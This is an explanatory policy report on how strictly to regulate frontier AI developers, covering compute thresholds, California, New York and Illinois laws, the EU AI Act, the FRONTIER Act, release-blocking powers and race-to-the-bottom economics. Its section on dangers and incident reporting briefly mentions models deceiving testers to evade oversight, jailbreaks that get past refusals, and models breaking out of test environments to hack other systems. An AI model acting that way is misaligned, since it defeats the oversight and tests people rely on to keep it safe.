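# Regulating developers of the most powerful AI models: the case for strict rules and the timing objection

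## What frontier developers are and what the dispute is about

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model that is among the most capable at a given time. It is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer sets these numbers by running huge quantities of text, code and images through the model, a process called training, until the model can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Frontier developers are the companies that train these models, not the far more numerous companies that build products on top of them.

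Since 2023, legislators, researchers and the companies have argued over how strictly the law should regulate frontier developers. Some think it is enough for developers to publish their safety plans. Others want the state to make them test their models, admit outside auditors and, if the results are bad enough, keep a model off the market. Much of the dispute is about timing. Many people who expect strict rules to become necessary think it is too early to write them, while their opponents reply that it will be too late if we wait until everyone agrees.

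### The companies and the computing threshold

Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, covers five of the leaders: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to computing power equal to roughly 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as a yardstick. SpaceXAI had the least of the five, at about 0.6 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Which other companies belong in the group is partly a matter of judgment. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, also included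 France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek.

Helen Toner and Timothy Fist, who ran a series of expert workshops on the subject in 2023, pointed out that "frontier" can mean models at the cutting edge or any model above a fixed level of risk. The difference matters for law because a rule for the cutting edge stops covering a model once better ones overtake it, even though the model has become no safer. A rule based on a fixed level of risk still covers that model, and it covers more of the industry each year. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the founding paper of the debate, uses the risk-based meaning and defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety.

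It is hard to check whether a model could have dangerous capabilities before anyone has built it, so lawmakers have mostly used training compute instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. California and New York set the threshold above which their rules apply at 10^26 FLOP, and the European Union set its threshold at 10^25. The California Department of Technology counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning towards the total.

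Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of California's figure of 10^26, and that training Grok-3, from 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26. An H100 chip can perform at most around 10^15 FLOP a second, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that. On those assumptions, 10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 chips about a month. It would have taken OpenAI's entire estimated fleet at the end of 2025 less than two days if the fleet did nothing else.

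Compute has advantages as a legal test. Toner and Fist noted that it correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, that regulators can measure it fairly easily, and that it automatically exempts small firms. But they doubted that it would be enough on its own for long. New training methods may need less compute, and a fixed threshold encourages developers to stay just below it, much as some American bank customers split their payments because banks must report transactions above $10,000. A fixed threshold also becomes less selective as more models pass it. Sexton cites a projection of 239 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. Some proposals therefore add a financial threshold. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI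 research.

### Why the rules aim at developers

Most product rules apply where people use the product, such as in a hospital or a bank. Anderljung and colleagues thought such rules were useful for AI but insufficient for the most powerful models.

A developer may not know everything its model can do. Average performance improves smoothly as compute grows, but particular skills can appear abruptly (researchers dispute how real these jumps are), and users keep discovering new ones after release by rewording requests or connecting the model to new tools. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but determined users find phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusal. Training a frontier model costs a fortune, but running it costs very little, so many more people can misuse one than can build one. *Frontier AI Regulation* reports that users posted the weights of Meta's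 LLaMA model on several websites within a week of Meta offering them to approved researchers in February 2023.

A dangerous capability can therefore reach criminals and hostile governments before any regulator of banks or hospitals has heard of it, and criminals would not apply for a permit to use it. Frontier developers, by contrast, are few, rich and easy to find, and they hold the model before its release, when everyone else can still be kept away from it.

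Developer rules alone are not a complete policy. Sexton observes that scams, deepfakes and discrimination often involve models well behind the frontier, and that agentic systems (software that lets a model operate a computer by itself) create risks that a rule covering only the model will miss.

### The dangers that the proposals list

Proposals for strict rules usually concern catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties or very large damage. SB 53, California's 2025 statute on frontier models, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The statute excludes harm from information that is already public in much the same form elsewhere. This exclusion reflects the view, which Anderljung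 and colleagues also insisted on, that what counts is how much a model adds to what a wrongdoer could do without it.

Four dangers recur. Anthropic's framework names all of them.

- **Cyberattack:** a model finds and exploits flaws in software, at a speed or scale that human attackers could not manage.
- **Biological weapons:** a model gives someone without expert training the help needed to make or spread a dangerous pathogen.
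- **Loss of control:** a model evades the oversight of its developer or user, for instance by deceiving the people who test it.
- **Automated AI research:** AI systems do the work of building better AI systems.

Automated research differs from the other three risks because it harms nobody directly. Anthropic includes it because it could accelerate the others, leaving less time to deal with them. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it. The European list is longer than any American one and extends to large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of nine frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS.

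### From a promise to a licence

"Regulation" covers very different burdens here, and people who say they support it may mean anything on the following ladder.

| Obligation | What the developer has to do | Who decides on a release |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | Follow a safety plan of its own, with no legal penalty for dropping it | The developer |
| Disclosure | Publish the plan and report serious incidents, truthfully | The developer |
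| Mandatory testing | Test its models for the listed dangers | The developer, with results in hand |
| Independent audit | Give outsiders enough access to check the tests and reach their own verdict | The developer, under outside scrutiny |
| Power to block | Answer to an authority that can forbid or reverse a release | The developer, unless the state steps in |
| Licence | Obtain permission before release, and perhaps before training | The state |

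A law that requires only disclosure is a transparency law. Strict rules start with mandatory testing, but the largest change comes when the final decision on release moves from the company to an authority, through either a power to block models or a licensing requirement. If the authority does nothing, the company can release its model under a power to block but not under a licensing requirement. An understaffed agency would therefore be too lenient if it had a power to block, and would obstruct releases if it had to license them.

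Laws do not always fit a single category. California's is a transparency law, but it also requires large developers to follow the plans they publish, so those plans are binding even though the companies decide what they contain. CSIS found that, in general, the strictest state proposals failed and the moderate ones passed.

Liability is separate from the obligations above, and a legislature can combine it with any of them. It makes a developer pay for damage after it happens, without specifying how the developer should have prevented it. Anthropic proposes that complying with a federal regime should give no immunity from claims under state law. It is less clear whether liability could replace regulation in some settings, and Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left that question open in their own summary of the 2023 paper. A company can pay only up to what it owns, and the damage from a pandemic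 could exceed that.

### The 2023 proposal and what followed

Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks. The first was a process for writing safety standards, in which developers, academics and consumer representatives would turn early good practice into requirements that a state could later enforce. The paper also suggested initial standards. Developers would assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably it does what people intend, bring in outside experts, decide how to release the model based on the assessed risk, and repeat the assessment as users find new ways to extend it. They would not release a model with severe risks that nobody could confidently reduce.

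The second block was visibility for regulators. Officials cannot aim rules at an industry they do not understand, so the paper called for disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers. The third was compliance, with options ranging from voluntary certification, through an authority with power to fine, to licensing. The paper compared a licence for release to the approval of a drug. It also considered a licence for development, since thieves can steal a model before release and a company can use it internally for months. It cited as a precedent the special certificates that American law requires for experimental aircraft.

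The authors judged self-regulation inadequate but did not go as far as the strictest regulators. They reserved licensing for activities where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and milder methods looked insufficient, and they thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023. They wrote that acting too early risked "ossification" (fixing rules around knowledge that will soon be out of date) and badly aimed burdens, including on safety research. A regulator without enough expertise might also end up captured by the firms it supervised. But they warned against moving too slowly relative to AI as well. Several of the paper's contributors worked at companies developing these models, and Anderljung, Schuett and Trager said it was healthy to be suspicious for that reason.

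Later in 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety and Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit. In 2024 leading companies signed safety commitments in Seoul, the European Union enacted its AI Act, and California's governor vetoed a bill, SB 1047. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act became law in 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model. In June OpenAI and Anthropic proposed federal legislation, and the federal government introduced a voluntary testing scheme and issued an export control directive against two Anthropic models. By August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, counted three states with frontier laws and reported that the administration was regularly preventing releases based on unspecified criteria. In October Epoch AI placed the best open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, six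 to seven months behind the closed models in cyber capability.

### Two arguments about time

The delay argument is that AI advances faster than governments legislate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI models could barely produce a sensible line of code four years earlier and now wrote most of the software at the leading AI firms. He added that Congress can take several years to act. If a dangerous model arrives within those years, the rule comes after the harm. It may also come after the state has lost the means to enforce it. Nobody can recall weights that a developer has published. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that compute thresholds work only while dangerous models need large clusters of chips that someone can monitor. If developers learn to spread a training run across many small clusters, each of them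 permitted, governments would have to monitor far more of the world's computing to get the same protection.

The timing objection holds that nobody yet knows which tests reveal a catastrophic danger, so a strict law written today would probably require some useless tests and omit some vital ones. Amodei reports that when Anthropic set fixed safety requirements for its future models, the likely result was that items of little importance took up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. Anthropic could rewrite its policy, but statutes are hard to amend. The institutions needed to support regulation are also young. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for a federal regime and concluded that most of what the regime would need to function "has yet to be built."

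Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made the sharpest version of the timing objection in 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*. Ball argued that waiting would produce a law based on evidence, and that it would probably come from the federal government, which was better placed to regulate than California. Ball wrote that anyone who thinks waiting is dangerous has to believe three things: that models will leap from nearly harmless to catastrophic, that they will then be out of anyone's control, and that governments will do nothing during the 6 to 18 months in which this happens. Ball found the leap fairly believable but rejected the idea that governments would do nothing, citing how fast Washington acted in the pandemic. The federal actions of June 2026, two months after Mythos, suggest that Ball was right about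 how governments would respond.

But the delay argument requires fewer assumptions than Ball says. Waiting is safe if the time between clear evidence of a danger and the harm itself is longer than the time needed to respond, which includes passing a law, hiring staff and building tests that work. Waiting can fail even without a sudden leap or an indifferent government. A government that starts at once and takes three years to respond will still be late if the harm comes one year after the warning. An emergency order can make the response much faster, but it would be improvised.

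The timing objection concerns a different quantity, the chance that a rule written now targets the right danger. That chance can be low even when *R* exceeds *W*. In that case, a law passed today would probably target the wrong danger, a law passed in three years would be late, and both camps would be right about the situation. They would still have to compare the damage from each mistake and how easily each can be reversed. In a December 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ball still feared that society would lock itself into a bad arrangement by trying to control AI.

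Some measures help in either case, because they shorten *R* without relying heavily on today's tests. In 2023, Toner and Fist recommended a registry of large models for roughly this reason. They thought it was too early to make assessments mandatory, because there was no agreed set of tests, and they expected the office running the registry to build the knowledge that stricter rules would need.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has held both positions. Amodei says the nature of the risks was too uncertain for binding rules in 2023 and 2024, so Anthropic backed transparency. By June 2026, Amodei thought "the risks are clearly here" and wanted mandatory testing and a government power to block models. These positions are consistent if the evidence really did change in between. Anthropic would be subject to such rules but might also gain from them if they burdened its rivals more, so Amodei's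 word does not settle the matter.

Other opponents of strict rules have objections that do not depend on timing. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the technology investor David Sacks had dismissed Amodei's plan as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted queues of models awaiting approval and a handicap in competing with China. If Sacks is right, better tests and clearer evidence would not solve these problems, because models would still have to wait for approval and the handicap would remain.

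## What strict rules would require of a developer

This section follows a hypothetical company's new AI model from planning to release. The company earns more than $5 billion a year, spends more than $10 billion a year on developing AI, and sells its models across America and Europe. It is about to train the new model, which will take 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The example is convenient because the company is big enough to fall into the top tier of every law and bill described below.

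Four laws matter to the company. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be close to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and its most demanding duty, an annual audit, starts in 2028. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers in August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's separate duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring.

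No federal statute binds developers. The executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that a company that departs from it faces bad publicity but no legal penalty. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, has agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. The imagined company could decline to take part, but the government might still intervene. The export control directive of June 2026 barred people who were not American citizens from Anthropic's two models.

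### Before training starts

The company must first notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model's training will pass 10^25 FLOP. This model will use thirty times that amount. A smaller model might also be covered, since the EU can designate one directly if it poses a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the state's Department of Financial Services. According to Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the statement lists the company's main owners and its contacts, and the company must renew it every two years. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The department bills developers for the cost of running the scheme but does not assess their models,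 so the scheme is a form of registration rather than licensing.

Writing the safety framework takes more work. California and New York require every frontier developer with revenue above $500 million to write one and follow it, and Illinois imposes a similar duty. The company must explain in it how it decides that a capability is dangerous, how it tests for that capability, which safeguards it applies, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using the model internally.

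The laws specify only the topics a company must address, so the company can set its danger threshold high or low and change it later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. John Bailey, who compared the three state laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), thinks this is the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

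The most detailed federal proposal would take some of that freedom away. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The bill sorts developers into three tiers:

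- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP would publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also need a framework and an annual audit.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also need a licensed outside verifier, whose job is described below.

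The middle tier would cover a laboratory that spends heavily but sells little, which California's revenue test would miss. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Under Secretary could raise all of these figures but could not lower them.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) would stop companies from choosing their own danger thresholds. The government's standards institute, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish a common hazard scale within six months. It would work like the biosafety levels that tell a laboratory which precautions a pathogen requires. The imagined company would find its model's level on the scale and apply the safeguards listed for it. Six months seems very short, since developers know their own models far better than any agency does and have not agreed on a common scale themselves.

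### Testing the model

Neither California nor New York requires a developer to run any particular test on a trained model, as Gluck observes, and it is unclear how much testing would be enough to comply. The developer must carry out the assessments described in its own framework and publish a summary of the results by the day of release. A developer with a vague framework can therefore get by with light testing, but because the summary is public, a competitor's more thorough report may embarrass it.

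In Europe, the AI Act directly requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods. These include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something harmful. The developer must then reduce the risks it finds. Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice for the Commission, which turns these short provisions into working procedures. A developer that signs the code gives the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, while one that does not sign has to convince the office that it complies in some other way.

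Several American proposals would put the government in charge of testing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Department of Energy to run an evaluation programme that developers above a compute threshold would have to join before putting a model on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues for mandatory vetting to decide whether a model is safe to release, and cites America's long history of checking other products that affect public health. Anthropic's June 2026 framework also includes mandatory testing.

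The FRONTIER Act would set an unusually explicit standard for judging test results. A model would pass if its anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a verifier estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that the new model helps someone start a pandemic, and a death toll of one million if that happens. The expected loss is 100 lives. If the verifier also expects the model's medical uses to save 200 lives, the model passes.

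Nobody has good numbers for this calculation. If the chance of a pandemic were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be 1,000 lives and the same model would fail by a wide margin. No existing test can distinguish between those two probabilities. The definition also allows a model with large enough expected benefits to pass, however bad its worst case. A standard with a limit on risk would forbid release above a stated probability of mass casualties, whatever the benefits. It would need the same unreliable estimate of probability, but the developer could not offset a high estimate with an optimistic forecast of cured diseases.

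### Bringing in outsiders

So far, developers have mostly checked themselves. According to CSIS, New York's bill at first required outside evaluation but lost the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Both laws only require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

Illinois's law is the first in America to require a large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*), and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the requirement as a shift from documenting how a company manages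 risk to demonstrating that its procedures work as intended.

An Illinois auditor will check whether the company did what its safety framework promised, not whether the framework was any good. A company that promised to ask its model fifty questions about dangerous pathogens would pass by asking all fifty, even if a competent biologist would have thought the questions useless.

The FRONTIER Act summary describes both kinds of check. Every developer in the middle and top tiers would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Top-tier developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards were adequate, using the test of benefits against risks. It could see unredacted records at any time.

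Each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence. It could update its tests much faster than Congress can amend a statute, and the bill would require it to explain how it would keep them current. But the developer would choose which IVO to retain, and would have a reason to prefer a lenient one. The main safeguard against this would be the Under Secretary, who would have to find every applicant's plan adequate before licensing it.

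Under the bill, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and disclose where its money came from. It would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix that the developer then ignored. A verifier would thus have a lot to lose from being too lenient. It might respond by recommending every fix it could think of, so that whatever went wrong later was on its list. The developer would then have trouble telling which recommendations mattered.

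It is unclear who could do this work. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column in CPA Practice Advisor, noted that the Illinois statute leaves the question unanswered. Brundage (2026) observed that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts do. Accountants know how to audit but mostly cannot evaluate a model, and many who can evaluate one have worked for the companies they would audit. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on whether the verifiers remain independent.

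The audits will not begin soon. The deadline for the first audits under the FRONTIER Act would fall one year after enactment, so even if the bill became law on January 1, 2027, a company could wait until January 2028 to hire its auditor. The Illinois audits also begin in 2028.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would instead station a permanent team of federal examiners inside each leading company, as the government already does at large banks and nuclear power plants. The examiners would have full access to the company's premises and models and would review the safeguards while the company was building the model. For the imagined company, the main change would be in timing. An on-site examiner could object to a bad decision the day it was made, whereas an annual auditor might arrive eight months later. The examiner would also already know the model well when the time came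 to decide on its release. The danger is that examiners who spend years in one company's offices may come to see things as the company does.

### Stopping a release

A developer does not need approval to release a model in America or Europe. In America, it publishes a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, and can put the model on sale the same day. In Europe, however, the European Commission can demand access to a model, evaluate it, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

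The FRONTIER Act would give the American government a comparable power. Suppose the company's IVO concludes a week before the planned release that the model gives amateurs real help in making a pathogen. The bill's procedure would then run as follows.

1. If the IVO determines that the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on the basis of a preliminary determination. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close for that. The order expires after 45 days.
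3. To keep the model off the market for longer, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which expires after 90 days. Renewing it takes a fresh finding.
4. The company can ask for a fast administrative hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington, and from there to the appeals court.

An order could also stop the company from using the model internally or developing it further. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

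The bill's weak point is the test for when the Secretary can stop a model. Like California's law, the bill requires a catastrophic risk only to be "foreseeable and material", and it defines an imminent one as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On a literal reading, a foreseeable risk that exists today is already present, so "imminent" adds very little. A Secretary who wanted to stop a model could argue that almost any dangerous capability justified stopping it. Judges might well read the definition more narrowly, but the company would not find out until it was in court, with its model already off the market.

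Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill leaves the initial decision to release a dangerous model with the developer, which has a strong incentive to go ahead. The group credits the bill with letting the government step in afterwards. That is useless for an open-weight model, where the order would have to come before release and someone would have to warn the Secretary in time. The IVO would do this for a very large developer. A smaller developer would have no IVO, so the Secretary would have to rely on the developer's own reports or happen to learn of the danger another way.

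Mandatory vetting before release would solve that problem, but the rules would have to settle what happens when the tester is late. Existing American law contains both possible answers. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, and can go ahead if officials do nothing. A drug company must wait until the regulator finishes reviewing its application, however long that takes. The FRONTIER Act resembles merger law because its deadlines apply to the government. If the Secretary issues an order and then forgets about it, the order lapses.

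An agency that is too small will cause problems whether or not developers must wait for its approval. Suppose it can examine ten models a year properly and developers submit thirty. If developers can release models the agency hasn't reviewed, twenty reach the public unexamined each year. If they must wait, the backlog grows by twenty a year. The agency could examine all thirty superficially and report more examinations, but that would probably be the worst outcome, because the public would believe the models had been properly checked.

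OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 includes evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports that can be compared between companies, third-party audits, and a "procurement gate", a condition on which models the government may buy. The Institute for Security and Technology argued that the blueprint reads like a list of obligations but is really a sequence, in which the most important items depend on prerequisites that OpenAI does not state. A gate can be enforced only to the extent that the agency behind it can test models. Anthropic's proposal and Sexton's have the same limit, which is a good reason to fund the testers before giving them the power to block models.

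An administration could also use a power to block models for political ends, delaying a critic's model while approving an ally's. This worry is plausible, given the unexplained blocks on releases that Americans for Responsible Innovation has reported. The FRONTIER Act would help by requiring each order to include its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. The Act's procedure would also become the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, though an official could presumably still give a different reason, such as export control.

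Favouritism by inaction is harder to prevent, because the Secretary would need a written finding to stop a critic's model but could spare a friend's by doing nothing. One provision might help a little by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive the verifiers' reports and referrals, so that people outside the administration would see any warning it ignored.

The SAFE AI Act, a rival House proposal, would also include an emergency power. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, describe this power as a targeted authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Their bill would let states adopt stronger rules, whereas the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for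 catastrophic risk.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such "kill switch" requirement in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

### When something goes wrong

If a developer discovers that someone has broken in and copied its model's weights, California's law may not require it to tell anyone. Gluck explains that California and New York define a "critical safety incident" identically. Unauthorised access to the weights counts only if it results in death or injury, and a loss of control counts only if it has caused harm. Deception by the model counts even if it causes no harm, provided it shows that the risk has materially increased. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report the theft itself and any loss of control.

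The difference matters because a near miss is often the best warning anyone gets. In presenting the SAFE AI outline, Jacobs complained of models that break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems. Under the two state laws, a developer would not have to report such an incident if it caused no harm and the model had not deceived the developer.

California gives companies 15 days to report a qualifying incident, and New York gives them 72 hours from when they have reasonable grounds to believe that one has occurred. Both states shorten the period to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European Code of Practice sets the deadline by type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health. California also requires companies to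 summarize every three months any catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. It protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they go to the state's attorney general, a protection that New York's law lacks.

The penalties are small relative to the company's budget. A company that spends $10 billion a year on AI development spends about $1.1 million an hour.

| Law or bill | Maximum civil penalty | Who enforces it | For the imagined company |
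|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | Under an hour of AI spending |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general | Under three hours, for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | At least $150 million |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | $1 million per violation per day | Federal and participating state attorneys general | About 4% of each day's AI spending |
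| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | $10 million per violation per day | Federal government | More than a third of each day's AI spending |

A company will not change a release decision worth billions of dollars to avoid a fine equal to an hour of its spending. In California, the pressure to comply must come mostly from publicity and the embarrassment of breaking a published promise. New York's attorney general can also ask a court to order a company to comply, and a rich company may fear that order more than the fine.

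### Where each measure stands

Congress has passed none of the bills. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists six sponsors from both parties and a referral to two House committees on 23 July. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for the committee to take up the bill in September and wanted to add rules on containing models during tests. The SAFE AI Act was only an outline when its sponsors presented it on 19 November, and they were still asking experts for comments on the text. The Senate was working on its own framework in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to its leaders asking for government-set safety standards and mandatory independent audits.

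The table places each measure at the highest step that it reaches on the ladder of obligations.

| Measure | Highest obligation | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary promise | In operation |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure, with a duty to follow the published plan | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure, with the same duty | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
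| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audit | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Power to block, mainly after release | In force |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Mandatory testing, by the government | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Power to block, in emergencies | In the House |
| SAFE AI Act | Power to block, in emergencies | Outline only |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Independent audit, with a gate on government purchases | Company proposal |
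| Anthropic's framework | Power to block | Company proposal |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Independent audit, by resident federal examiners | Policy proposal |
| Sexton's vetting plan | Licence | Think-tank proposal |

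## Why developers may take more risk than the public would accept

Most of the measures in that table let the developer decide whether to release a model. The main argument for limiting that freedom is economic. A developer that releases early keeps the profit, but if the model causes a disaster, most of the damage falls on people who had no say in the release. Economists call harm of this kind an externality, and governments have long used the idea to justify laws against pollution. Even a careful executive who weighs only the company's own gains and losses will release some models that the public would have wanted held back.

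### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a company worth $100 billion has finished a model. It can release the model now or spend six months on more tests and fixes. Releasing now earns it an extra $2 billion and gives its users an extra $3 billion of benefit, but adds some chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. (All these numbers are invented.)

The company cannot lose more than it is worth. Even if a court awarded the victims the full $1 trillion, they could collect only $100 billion. So the company weighs its $2 billion gain against the chance of disaster times $100 billion, and releases the model if the chance is below 2%. The public weighs the $5 billion combined gain of the company and its users against the chance times $1 trillion, so it would accept a chance of up to 0.5%.

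| Added chance of disaster | Company's expected loss | Everyone's expected loss | Company's choice | Public's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $0.3 billion | $3 billion | Release | Release |
| 1% | $1 billion | $10 billion | Release | Wait |
| 3% | $3 billion | $30 billion | Wait | Wait |

Between 0.5% and 2%, the company releases and the public would not. The range widens as the disaster gets bigger relative to the company.

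The gap can also vanish. If users gained $30 billion from the early release, the public would accept a risk of up to 3.2%, and the company, still stopping at 2%, would be too cautious. This is a serious objection, because innovators usually keep little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2%. At that rate the total gain is fifty times the profit, and the company takes too much risk only if the disaster would cost more than fifty times what the company is worth, or $5 trillion here. A pandemic could cost that much, since David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of covid-19 to the United States alone at about $16 trillion. The $1 billion of property damage that counts as catastrophic in California is far below that level. The externality argument is therefore a much stronger case for rules against the worst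 disasters than for rules against ordinary harm.

Nordhaus's figure covers the whole life of an innovation, though, while the company's decision in the example covers only six months. If a rival will sell a similar model in a few weeks, users lose very little by waiting.

The company may also expect to pay less than its full value. If it thinks a court is only 50% likely to hold it responsible, it will tolerate a 4% risk instead of 2%. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) thinks that courts would probably not hold developers liable under present law for various harms that arise when many AI agents interact, because establishing who caused them would be so hard.

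### What competition adds

Part of the $2 billion would come from customers who would otherwise have bought from a rival. This part is worth as much to the company as any other profit, but it is only a transfer from one firm to another, so it gives the public no reason to accept any risk.

The best-known model of such a race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody. A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity,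 or how much the team minds losing.

Suppose first that every team knows every other team's capability. The leader would like to be safe, but if it is too safe, the runner-up can overtake it by taking more risk. Call the leader's safety level *s*, its lead in capability *d*, and the enmity between teams *e*. To get ahead, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − *d*, which is then its chance of success. If it accepts defeat, its expected utility is *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader sets its safety no higher than *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

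A narrow lead is more likely when there are more teams. The table gives the average chance of disaster under full enmity. In the first two rows, capability varies between 0 and 1, so a team can make up for any lack of capability by taking risks. In the last two rows, capability varies between 0 and 4 and matters more.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Everyone knows everyone's |
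|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, skill matters less | 50% | 67% |
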